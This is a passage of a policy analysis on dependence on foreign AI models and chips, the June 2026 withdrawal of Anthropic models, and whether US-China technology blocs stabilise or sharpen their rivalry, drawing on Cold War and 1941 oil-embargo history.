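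Chinese companies are working on the problem. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes an AI model trained on chips from Moore Threads, another Chinese designer, to write kernels for those chips. DeepSeek's published software for the Ascend 950 should also spare other users some of the work Yu had to do. On this evidence, the second premise still holds for specialised software on Chinese chips, but it is getting weaker, and it is already weak for ordinary PyTorch programs moving between American chips.

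### Clouds, models and staff

A customer that rents plain servers can leave a cloud fairly easily. One that has stored years of data there and built its programs on the provider's own databases may have to rewrite those programs, and may still owe money under a long contract. Governments can reduce some of these obstacles. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the notice that cloud companies can demand from departing customers and is due to end most switching charges in January 2027, but customers may still have to rewrite their software.

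Using two clouds does not protect a customer from losing access to a model if both resell the same one. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June 2026 businesses lost Anthropic's models on the major cloud platforms at the same time, because the order applied to the developer.

Switching between AI models accessed over the internet is often easy. Developers who use OpenRouter can do it in minutes, although a company with complex AI agents must rewrite instructions and repeat its tests. Dependence is greatest when a model can do something its competitors cannot. A bank, for example, may need the best model available to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

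Downloaded models lock users in the least, because users can usually switch to another model and continue their work. AI Singapore, for example, has moved from Llama to Gemma and Qwen without abandoning its project. The main risk is that users could be left with an outdated model if the developer or its government withholds the next version.

Staff training also creates lock-in, though more slowly. The economist Paul David attributed the success of the QWERTY keyboard partly to the typing schools that taught it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Universities that teach CUDA may similarly lead employers to buy the Nvidia chips it runs on. Critics of David's account reply that a supplier can offer its own training. China's promise of 5,000 places for AI training and research in developing countries could work this way.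 General skills, such as preparing data or testing a model's answers, are useful with any supplier.

### Switching costs against the risk of a cut-off

Whether a user should switch depends on the cost of moving and the loss it expects if it stays. Suppose that a tax office uses an American model over a network. All the figures in this example are invented:

- Each year there is a 5% chance that the office loses the model and has to move in a hurry, which takes 90 days.
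- Each day without the model costs $500,000, so a cut-off costs $45 million.
- Moving to a downloaded model now would cost $12 million, plus $1 million a year in extra running costs.
- A tested fallback would cost $2 million to prepare and $1 million a year to maintain. It would shorten the interruption to 10 days, reducing the loss to $5 million.

Over five years, ignoring interest:

| Choice | Certain cost | Expected loss from cut-offs | Total |
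|---|---|---|---|
| Stay without a fallback | $0 | 5 × 5% × $45 million = $11.25 million | $11.25 million |
| Stay with a fallback | $7 million | 5 × 5% × $5 million = $1.25 million | $8.25 million |
| Move now | $17 million | $0 | $17 million |

The fallback is the cheapest choice. With it, the office should move only if it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 40%, compared with about 7.6% without it.

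The fallback greatly reduces the tax office's dependence but doesn't end its lock-in. The supplier could still raise its price by up to $1.75 million a year before moving became cheaper than staying, unless preparing the fallback had also made a full move easier. Governments that worry about being cut off therefore need different remedies from those that worry about being overcharged.

The loss also depends on how long the interruption lasts. It ends when the supplier restores the service or the user finds an adequate substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the second case and concludes that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. A well-funded intelligence service may find a substitute sooner than a small hospital.

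### What the withdrawal of June 2026 showed

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two newest models is the best evidence for the third premise, because such a cut-off had previously been only a theoretical risk. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped mid-task, and that the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

The episode provides less evidence about the fourth premise. The Commerce Department wanted to keep a hacking tool away from dangerous users, and there is no sign that it demanded anything from a foreign government in return for access. American customers lost the models too. The episode was also a limited test of lock-in, because Fable 5 came back after less than three weeks and other companies' models remained available. At the invented tax office, an interruption of that length would have cost about $9.5 million,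 a fifth of the loss from a 90-day interruption.

Woodward and Rogoyski think the American government may well withdraw access again, even though it quickly reversed the June withdrawal. Officials tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works, and Washington has since set up a process for reviewing new models. They also acknowledge that American developers have reason to resist cut-offs because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. That did not prevent the June withdrawal, and it is reasonable to plan for a second, although one case gives no basis for estimating how likely it is.

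### Remedies and their costs

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate what a country without a leading AI developer could afford. Their figures are rough orders of magnitude, and the last row divides their estimate for a large cluster among ten hypothetical partners:

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Political concessions | The supplier's government may break its promise |
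| Running models on computers at home | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are still imported |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | No right to the next version |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Results take years |
| Sharing a cluster of 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion, or $300 million to $500 million for each of ten countries | Partners must agree on who uses it |

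Access guarantees cost the least but are hard to make credible. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also cite GPS as a discouraging precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars.

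A promise is more believable when breaking it would hurt both sides. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines American chip companies need, and Taiwan has TSMC. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer, so relying on mutual dependence works best for those already strong in some part of the industry.

A country that falls back on an open-weight model needs the hardware to run it as well as the model's weights. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3. At $40,000 each, roughly the price Epoch AI's comparison implies for an Nvidia B300, the chips would cost about $2.6 million, not counting servers, networking and electricity. Almost any government could afford that, but one installation could not serve a whole country.

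The open-weight fallback is also politically vulnerable. In July 2026, an association of small technology companies wrote to the government in protest after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement supporting open weights. If such restrictions extended to American allies, those countries could lose access to new Chinese models as well as American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping domestic copies of the weights and regularly practising the switch from one model to the other. They suggest at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In June 2026, the White House also told American national security agencies to use diverse suppliers.

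Pooling lets countries build larger projects. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, as part of a programme meant to raise €200 billion. Isambard-AI, the leading British public supercomputer, uses about 5 megawatts of power, while a cluster for training the most advanced models uses about 25 to 35 times as much. Pooled capacity gives the members control over who uses the machines, but the European sites will still import their chips and so remain subject to American export licences.

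Training a leading model independently is unrealistic for nearly everyone. A single training run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and keeping up would require spending more each year. Matching an older model is much easier because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A country willing to wait two years would need only an eighth as much. A two-year-old model may be good enough to translate documents or sort tax returns, but it may not be able to defend a power grid against attackers who have the newest models.

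### Selling chips to China to keep it dependent

Some supporters of chip sales to China want the country to stay dependent on American chips. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Supporters argue that if these developers keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its research and fewer programmers to find bugs in its software, and Washington could still cut off supplies later.

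Arthur's model partly supports this argument. Huawei's software should improve as more people use it, and every company that stays with Nvidia slows that improvement. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after trying and failing to train on Ascend chips, and Chinese companies placed large orders for H200s, which suggests that many companies would have preferred to remain Nvidia customers.

But the argument assumes that the companies' preferences are decisive. Beijing was pursuing self-reliance well before the American controls, notably in its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015. It can act as the patient investor that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, accepting higher costs now to build a domestic technology. It has done so by keeping foreign chips out of state-funded data centres and holding back most H200 imports. Lutnick's remark may even have backfired. The Financial Times reported in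 August 2025 that Chinese leaders had found it insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

China's dependence on American chips gives Washington power only if it might stop the sales, but every threat to stop them gives China another reason to build its own. After the export controls of 2022 and 2023 and the halt to H20 sales in 2025, Chinese planners could not treat American supplies as secure.

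The sales would also have strengthened China in the meantime, which is Hirschman's supply effect. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. Washington would have handed over that capacity immediately in exchange for influence it might never be able to use.

Whatever its government wants, China still depends on American-designed chips, which the Institute for Progress expects to provide most of its computing power in 2027. But this dependence is mostly due to a shortage of good Chinese chips, and would probably shrink as the shortage eased. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that American sales can slow the move to Chinese chips among companies that are free to choose, but not that they can keep a large rival dependent when its government will pay for alternatives.

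### When dependence is worth accepting

For most countries, making everything at home would cost more than depending on others. A country that rents American computing power can spend its money on getting businesses and hospitals to use AI, and avoids owning chips that will soon be out of date. Renting makes sense if an interruption would be tolerable, a fallback covers the services that cannot stop, and other suppliers limit the price. A chain of shops that uses AI to plan deliveries can meet these conditions more easily than an air force can.

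Dependence can also make security promises enforceable. G42 needs more chips, so it has a strong reason to keep its monitoring system running. If it could buy equally good chips elsewhere, Washington would have much less power to insist on the monitoring. Similarly, developers can enforce conditions on people who use a model over a network but not on people who run downloaded copies. Measures that make a country less vulnerable to a cut-off can therefore also weaken the safeguards that come with access.

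The danger of AI justifies only some of the conditions that the United States sets for buyers. Requirements to guard chips and check customers are tied to that danger. When Washington also asks for investment in the United States or support in a war, it is using the buyer's dependence for other purposes, which gives the buyer more reason to reduce that dependence.

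## Whether division into blocs steadies or hardens the rivalry

The United States and China also depend on each other. Chinese companies still want chips designed in America, and American manufacturers need Chinese minerals for electronics and weapons. Separate technology blocs would gradually end this dependence. Some scholars of international politics would expect that to calm the rivalry, while others would expect it to make the rivalry more dangerous.

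Three kinds of evidence would help show whether the rivalry has become steadier. The first is whether crises, such as sudden export bans or military alerts, become rarer or milder. The second is whether either government expects to gain by acting first, for example by sabotaging the other's data centres or by skipping safety tests to finish a model sooner. The third is whether the two can still make, keep and renew agreements. A rivalry can be steady in some of these ways but not others. The United States and the Soviet Union went through several severe crises, yet they signed major arms control treaties and never fought each other directly.

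### Two powers or many

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made the classic argument for stability in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). A bipolar world has two powers far stronger than any other country. Waltz thought each would watch the other everywhere, because one's loss was the other's gain, so an aggressor could expect opposition. Both were also strong enough to lose an ally without panicking. He counted frequent crises as a good sign, because they showed that the two powers were resisting small changes before these could lead to war.

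Waltz (2000) added that as the number of powers grows, it becomes harder to judge how strong each one is and whether coalitions will hold. Two powers form a single pair that might fight, while five form ten pairs. Deutsch and Singer (1964) used similar arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion, expecting war to become rarer as the number of powers rose. When there are only two powers, each gives the other all its attention, but when there are five, each can give any one rival only a quarter of its attention on average, and an opponent may later become a partner.

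Waltz also saw a danger in a world with two great powers. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he argued that two powers are likely to overreact by treating minor events as crises, while the likely danger with many powers is miscalculation. The United States and China could overreact in this way to a dispute over who rents a few hundred chips in Malaysia.

### How blocs might calm the rivalry

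The case for blocs in AI begins with limiting the number of countries that can build the strongest models. If only two can, fewer governments can misuse the models or join a race, and only two have to agree to limit dangerous work. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who described the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for advanced AI chips.

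Chip controls limit who can train a model more than who can use one. Commey points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Countries also have more reasons to want AI than nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the comparison, notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful to hospitals and factories as well as armies. Countries denied access may resent their exclusion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international agreement on chips, predicts that critics will object to an unfair division between countries that are allowed a dangerous technology and countries that are not.

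Division into blocs may also steady the rivalry because a bloc's leader can police its members. According to the same proposal, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines joined the American controls because they shared Washington's concern about China and valued their alliances. They also have little reason to supply a country that would undercut their own safety rules. Washington has already used access to chips to make G42 accept monitoring, and it could refuse chips to a member that let criminals use its data centres.

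China has less power of this kind, because it mostly exports models that anyone can download and keep. The American government has not always kept to its own restrictions. It spent three years pressing allies to withhold technology from China and then let Nvidia sell H200s there. A bloc leader that protects the other members may also get drawn into their quarrels.

The most appealing argument for dividing into blocs is that two self-sufficient blocs could no longer coerce each other through trade. If American factories did not need Chinese gallium, a Chinese export ban would not matter. But a government that loses nothing when trade stops also has one less reason to avoid a confrontation. Supporters and critics of division mainly disagree about whether mutual dependence causes more trouble than it prevents.

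### What does not carry over from the Cold War

Waltz's two powers relied mainly on their own strength, so losing an ally mattered little. American AI companies rely on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. Losing Taiwan alone would cripple them. In this respect the American side is more like the coalitions whose strength Waltz thought hard to judge.

The two sides are also unsure how far apart they are. In September 2026 Trump put the American lead at a year or more, while the Institute for Progress estimated about six and a half months. An AI developer can catch up by using published weights, stealing unpublished ones or training on a rival model's answers, whereas the Cold War superpowers could not get each other's missiles by copying files. A government has less reason to hurry if it thinks its lead is safe than if it thinks it is about to lose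 it.

Nuclear weapons made a first strike pointless once each superpower could retaliate after being hit. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would have the same effect. If a model could disable an opponent's networks before the opponent responded, whoever used it first would have the advantage.

### The fear of being cut off

The political scientist Dale Copeland developed the main theory behind the opposing case in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2016) summarises the theory as saying that whether trade leads to peace or war depends on what states expect of future trade. A state that expects to keep buying what it needs has a reason to stay at peace, but one that expects its supplier to cut it off may prefer to act while it is still strong.

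A simplified version shows how the same dependence can work in both directions. Let p be the chance that trade continues:

expected value of peace = p × gain from trade − (1 − p) × loss from a cut-off

Suppose, using invented figures, that a moderately dependent state gains 100 if trade continues and loses 60 if it stops, while a heavily dependent state gains 150 or loses 150. Either state also loses 20 if it starts a confrontation.

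| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace, moderate dependence | Value of peace, heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 120 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | −12 | −60 |

The heavily dependent state gains the most from peace when it trusts its supplier. When p is 30%, however, it prefers confrontation, because it would lose 20 instead of 60. It switches to confrontation when p falls below about 43%, while the moderately dependent state switches only below 25%.

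Reducing dependence therefore eventually makes confrontation less attractive, as the case for blocs assumes. But export controls lower p immediately, while a country may need ten years to replace its supplier. The two theories are partly about different periods. Separate blocs might be stable once they exist, but the years spent separating could still be the most dangerous.

Copeland also describes a "trade–security dilemma", a term Hu (2021) highlights in a Chinese review of the book. A state that fears for its supplies may build up its armed forces or try to control their sources. Its trading partners feel threatened and restrict trade further, which confirms its original fear.

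Critics doubt how much the theory explains. Gartzke, another political scientist, argues that current and expected trade work in the same way, since a state that fights would lose either one. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that such accounts do not explain how expectations arise from objective features of the international system. A historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find officials who were pessimistic beforehand, so testing the theory on China would require knowing what its leaders expected before they acted.

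Some of what Chinese companies did fits the idea that expecting a cut-off prompts early action. They stockpiled foreign memory chips before American restrictions took effect, though stockpiling is far less serious than going to war.

### Leverage, third countries and Taiwan

A supplier also weakens its leverage by using it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how American controls raised the cost of AI development in China and pushed companies towards permitted hardware and more efficient models and software. Once these alternatives work well enough, a threat to withhold Nvidia chips loses force. China's mineral controls weaken its leverage in the same way, by giving other countries a reason to open mines and refineries.

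Washington's answer is that China will take a long time to become self-reliant in chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own chips, and that it was probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Since Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, it may even have been sensible for Washington to use its leverage early.

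Rival blocs also compete for other countries. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale quote CSIS analyst Greg Poling, who expects the burden on Singapore and Malaysia to grow until they have to choose a side. Beijing may punish countries that side with Washington, as it punished South Korea for accepting American missile defences. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown* reports that two Malaysian companies exposed to data-centre construction lost nearly 20% of their market value the day after BIS announced its November 2026 rule.

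During the Cold War, competition for third countries contributed to wars in Korea, Vietnam and Angola. Competition over data centres has so far produced cheap loans, free AI models and places on training courses, and countries that both sides want can demand better terms. The competition becomes more dangerous when one side treats a country's purchases from the other as hostile, because the country can then no longer satisfy both.

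Taiwan is the most important third country. Many analysts have argued that its chip factories help protect it, since a war would deprive both China and the United States of chips they need. Division into blocs weakens both countries' reliance on Taiwan. American rules already keep Chinese designers from using TSMC's best processes for AI chips, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona. After the November rule, Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

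The protection Taiwan gets from its chipmaking may never have been strong. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed, and Xi still raises the claim often. A China that relies less on Taiwanese chips would lose less in a war, but it would also gain less by capturing the factories. The greater worry may be that Washington might become less willing to defend Taiwan once the United States could make the chips at home.

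### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The Cold War was the longest test of a divided technology trade. Western governments coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty and allowed any member to veto a decision. CoCom is one of the precedents that Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other during the Cold War, but their nuclear weapons are a more obvious reason than their lack of trade. CoCom's export controls did not prevent severe crises over Berlin and Cuba. But rivals can evidently make agreements without economic leverage over each other. The two governments limited nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972, although neither depended much on the other's goods.

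The United States had difficulty policing its own bloc during the Cold War. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment built in Europe under American licences. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to deliver it anyway, and Washington gave way after about five months. In the same period a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Washington has a stronger position in AI, because a company that defies it can lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

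Whether the controls did much to hold back Soviet technology is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that they did. Being cut off did not make the Soviet Union self-reliant in computing. Its planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines, and the industry remained behind. This weakens the general claim that controls create strong competitors. But the Soviet failure is a poor guide to China's prospects, because China has large private companies, a huge home market and far more contact with foreign engineers.

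### Japan's oil in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the case that best fits Copeland's theory, and he examines it at length. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, the British and Dutch governments took similar steps, and the oil shipments stopped. Japan had enough oil in storage for about two years, and less if it went to war. On 6 September its leaders resolved to be ready for war by late October. They attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and began seizing territory across South-East Asia, soon including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

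Japan's ambitions predated the embargo, since it had been fighting in China since 1937. But the embargo gave Japanese leaders a reason to act soon, because each month they waited, their fleet had less fuel and the American navy had more ships.

Roosevelt's order still allowed companies to apply for licences to sell oil, but officials refused to release the frozen money to pay for it. The historian Jonathan Utley argues that these officials imposed a stricter embargo than Roosevelt had intended, and by September reversing it would have looked weak. Case-by-case licensing carries the same risk today. If BIS refuses almost every application under its November rule, Chinese leaders may see this as a total ban, even though no president announced one.

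The comparison is weaker for chips themselves. A navy burns its oil, but a data centre can run the same chips for years, and an army can fight without the newest ones. China also has nothing like the East Indies to seize, because TSMC's factories would soon stop without foreign machines, chemicals, software and engineers. Above all, Beijing has kept most of the H200s on offer out of the mainland, whereas Japan's leaders would not have refused oil. China's government seems to expect further cut-offs, but it has responded by building substitutes and thinks it has time to do so.

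### Trade between blocs since 2022

In *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), Gita Gopinath, then the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund, and three colleagues found that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between countries in opposing blocs fell by about 12% relative to trade within blocs, and direct investment by about 20%. They used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from their size, the distance between them and similar factors.

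In this case a war came before the division, so the study cannot show that blocs make rivalries harsher. Most of the evidence has the same problem, because governments divide their trade when relations are already bad.

Its more useful finding is that goods that used to go directly between the blocs began to pass through "connector" countries outside both, such as Vietnam and Mexico. The early Cold War had no real equivalent to these connectors. Gopinath and colleagues thought they had probably made world trade more resilient without necessarily reducing either side's dependence on the other. Malaysia has played a similar role for computing power by hosting American chips that Chinese companies rent. BIS's November rule closes part of that route, which may improve American security but also removes a way for both sides to keep doing business while their governments argue.

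### American and Chinese controls since 2022

The exchange of measures between Washington and Beijing is the most direct test. The main steps up to September 2026 were:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December |
| Mid-2023 | | Ban on Micron's chips in key infrastructure; licences for gallium and germanium |
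| October 2023 | Wider chip controls | Licences for graphite |
| December 2024 | Controls on memory, machines and more companies | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Controls on seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Much broader rare-earth controls |
| End of October 2025 | One-year pause on the latest controls | One-year pause on the latest controls |
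| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Limits on H200 imports |
| September 2026 | Truce extended by two months | Truce extended by two months |

The sequence of measures up to October 2025 supports the view that division hardens a rivalry. Chinese measures grew from licence requirements to a ban aimed at one country, and then to controls on materials that factories everywhere need. Some responses came very quickly. China announced its December 2024 ban a day after the new American controls.

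The truce is harder for either theory to explain fully. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped push Washington to back down in 2025. Infostart's *Donald Trump méltatja a kínai alkut, ami szakértők szerint csak tűzszünet* (2025), a Hungarian article on the leaders' meeting in Busan, South Korea, reports that Washington also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten points to 47% and dropped a threatened extra tariff of 100%.

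Mutual dependence thus helped to escalate the dispute and then to stop it. Two self-sufficient blocs would have had no reason to start this particular fight, but they would also have had less reason to end it. Other explanations for the truce are that Trump wanted China to buy American soybeans before the midterm elections and that he values his personal relationship with Xi.

The agreement has not made either government much more confident. The first pause lasted a year, and the extensions have lasted about two months each. Experts quoted by Infostart had predicted a series of short-lived deals, because neither side could defeat the other or afford a full trade war.

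### The summit of November 2026

AI became part of the trade talks in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposed system in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this round included the first AI dialogue held within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

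On 11 November Bessent said that the United States and China had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). No account of a separate session that month had appeared by early December, so the September meeting is the only one in 2026 that both governments clearly treated as an AI dialogue.

BIS announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted on the rule, but asked for more talks first.

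The summit went ahead on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi asks that AI always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

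The meeting produced very little on trade and chips. bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that Beijing's account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, and that rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing now keeps its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

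On 24 November Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, despite the threat of countermeasures a week earlier. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need licences during the pause and that China still bans sales to the American military (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). On 23 November Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of chip sales, as chief executive with Trump's help.

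The calm ended on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 November Beijing said that exporters of certain advanced robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the licence requirement tit-for-tat, after American restrictions on foreign robots in July. Hours after Beijing's announcement, American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* adds that Washington might double the planned tariff if trade talks collapsed. By early December, Beijing had not announced any measure that it tied directly to the rule on rented chips.

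Judged by its crises, the rivalry has been steadier since the Busan meeting. Neither government has since imposed controls as broad as those of October 2025, although smaller measures continue. The two can also still bargain, though only for short extensions and general principles.

There is little sign that the United States and China feel less pressure to race. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Lim and Wen quote him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, and that neither has consistently behaved as if it were in one. China does not talk publicly about reaching superintelligence first, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. But the H200 sales are weak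 evidence that Washington had stopped competing, because they were meant to keep Chinese developers dependent.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

Division into blocs is more likely to steady the rivalry if Chinese leaders can see a way back to normal trade. Controls with fixed thresholds and published conditions for relaxing them are less alarming than a rule that can tighten at any time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement that would offer China more chips in return for assurances that outsiders could verify. Such assurances would be hard to verify because neither government can yet reliably check how the other uses its data centres.

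Congress could steady the rivalry or harden it. Four chip security bills were waiting for a vote in November 2026, and Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections. Writing controls into law would give Beijing less hope of relief, but also less reason to threaten to restrict mineral exports, because the president could no longer trade the controls away.

Whether division steadies the rivalry also depends on how quickly each side reduces its dependence on the other. The current truce works because each side can hurt the other quickly. China is trying to replace American chips, and the United States is stockpiling minerals and paying for new mines. If both succeed at about the same pace, they could end up less exposed without either feeling trapped. If one is about to succeed first, the other has a reason to carry out its threats before they stop working.

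Third countries can help steady the rivalry as long as they may buy from both sides. If Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese companies, it has reason to keep the peace between the two powers, and its data centres let them continue some business. Demanding that such countries choose a side would remove that buffer and force Beijing and Washington to respond whenever one of them switched.

AI incidents need a channel that stays open when other talks fail. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track Two talks, which helped prepare the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Official channels are more fragile. China cut off direct talks between the two armed forces in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two leaders did not agree to restore them until their 2023 summit. The AI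 dialogue of September 2026 was part of the trade talks, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce lapses and the AI talks stop with it, an AI system that attacked the wrong network in January might leave officials on both sides without an official channel for discussing it.
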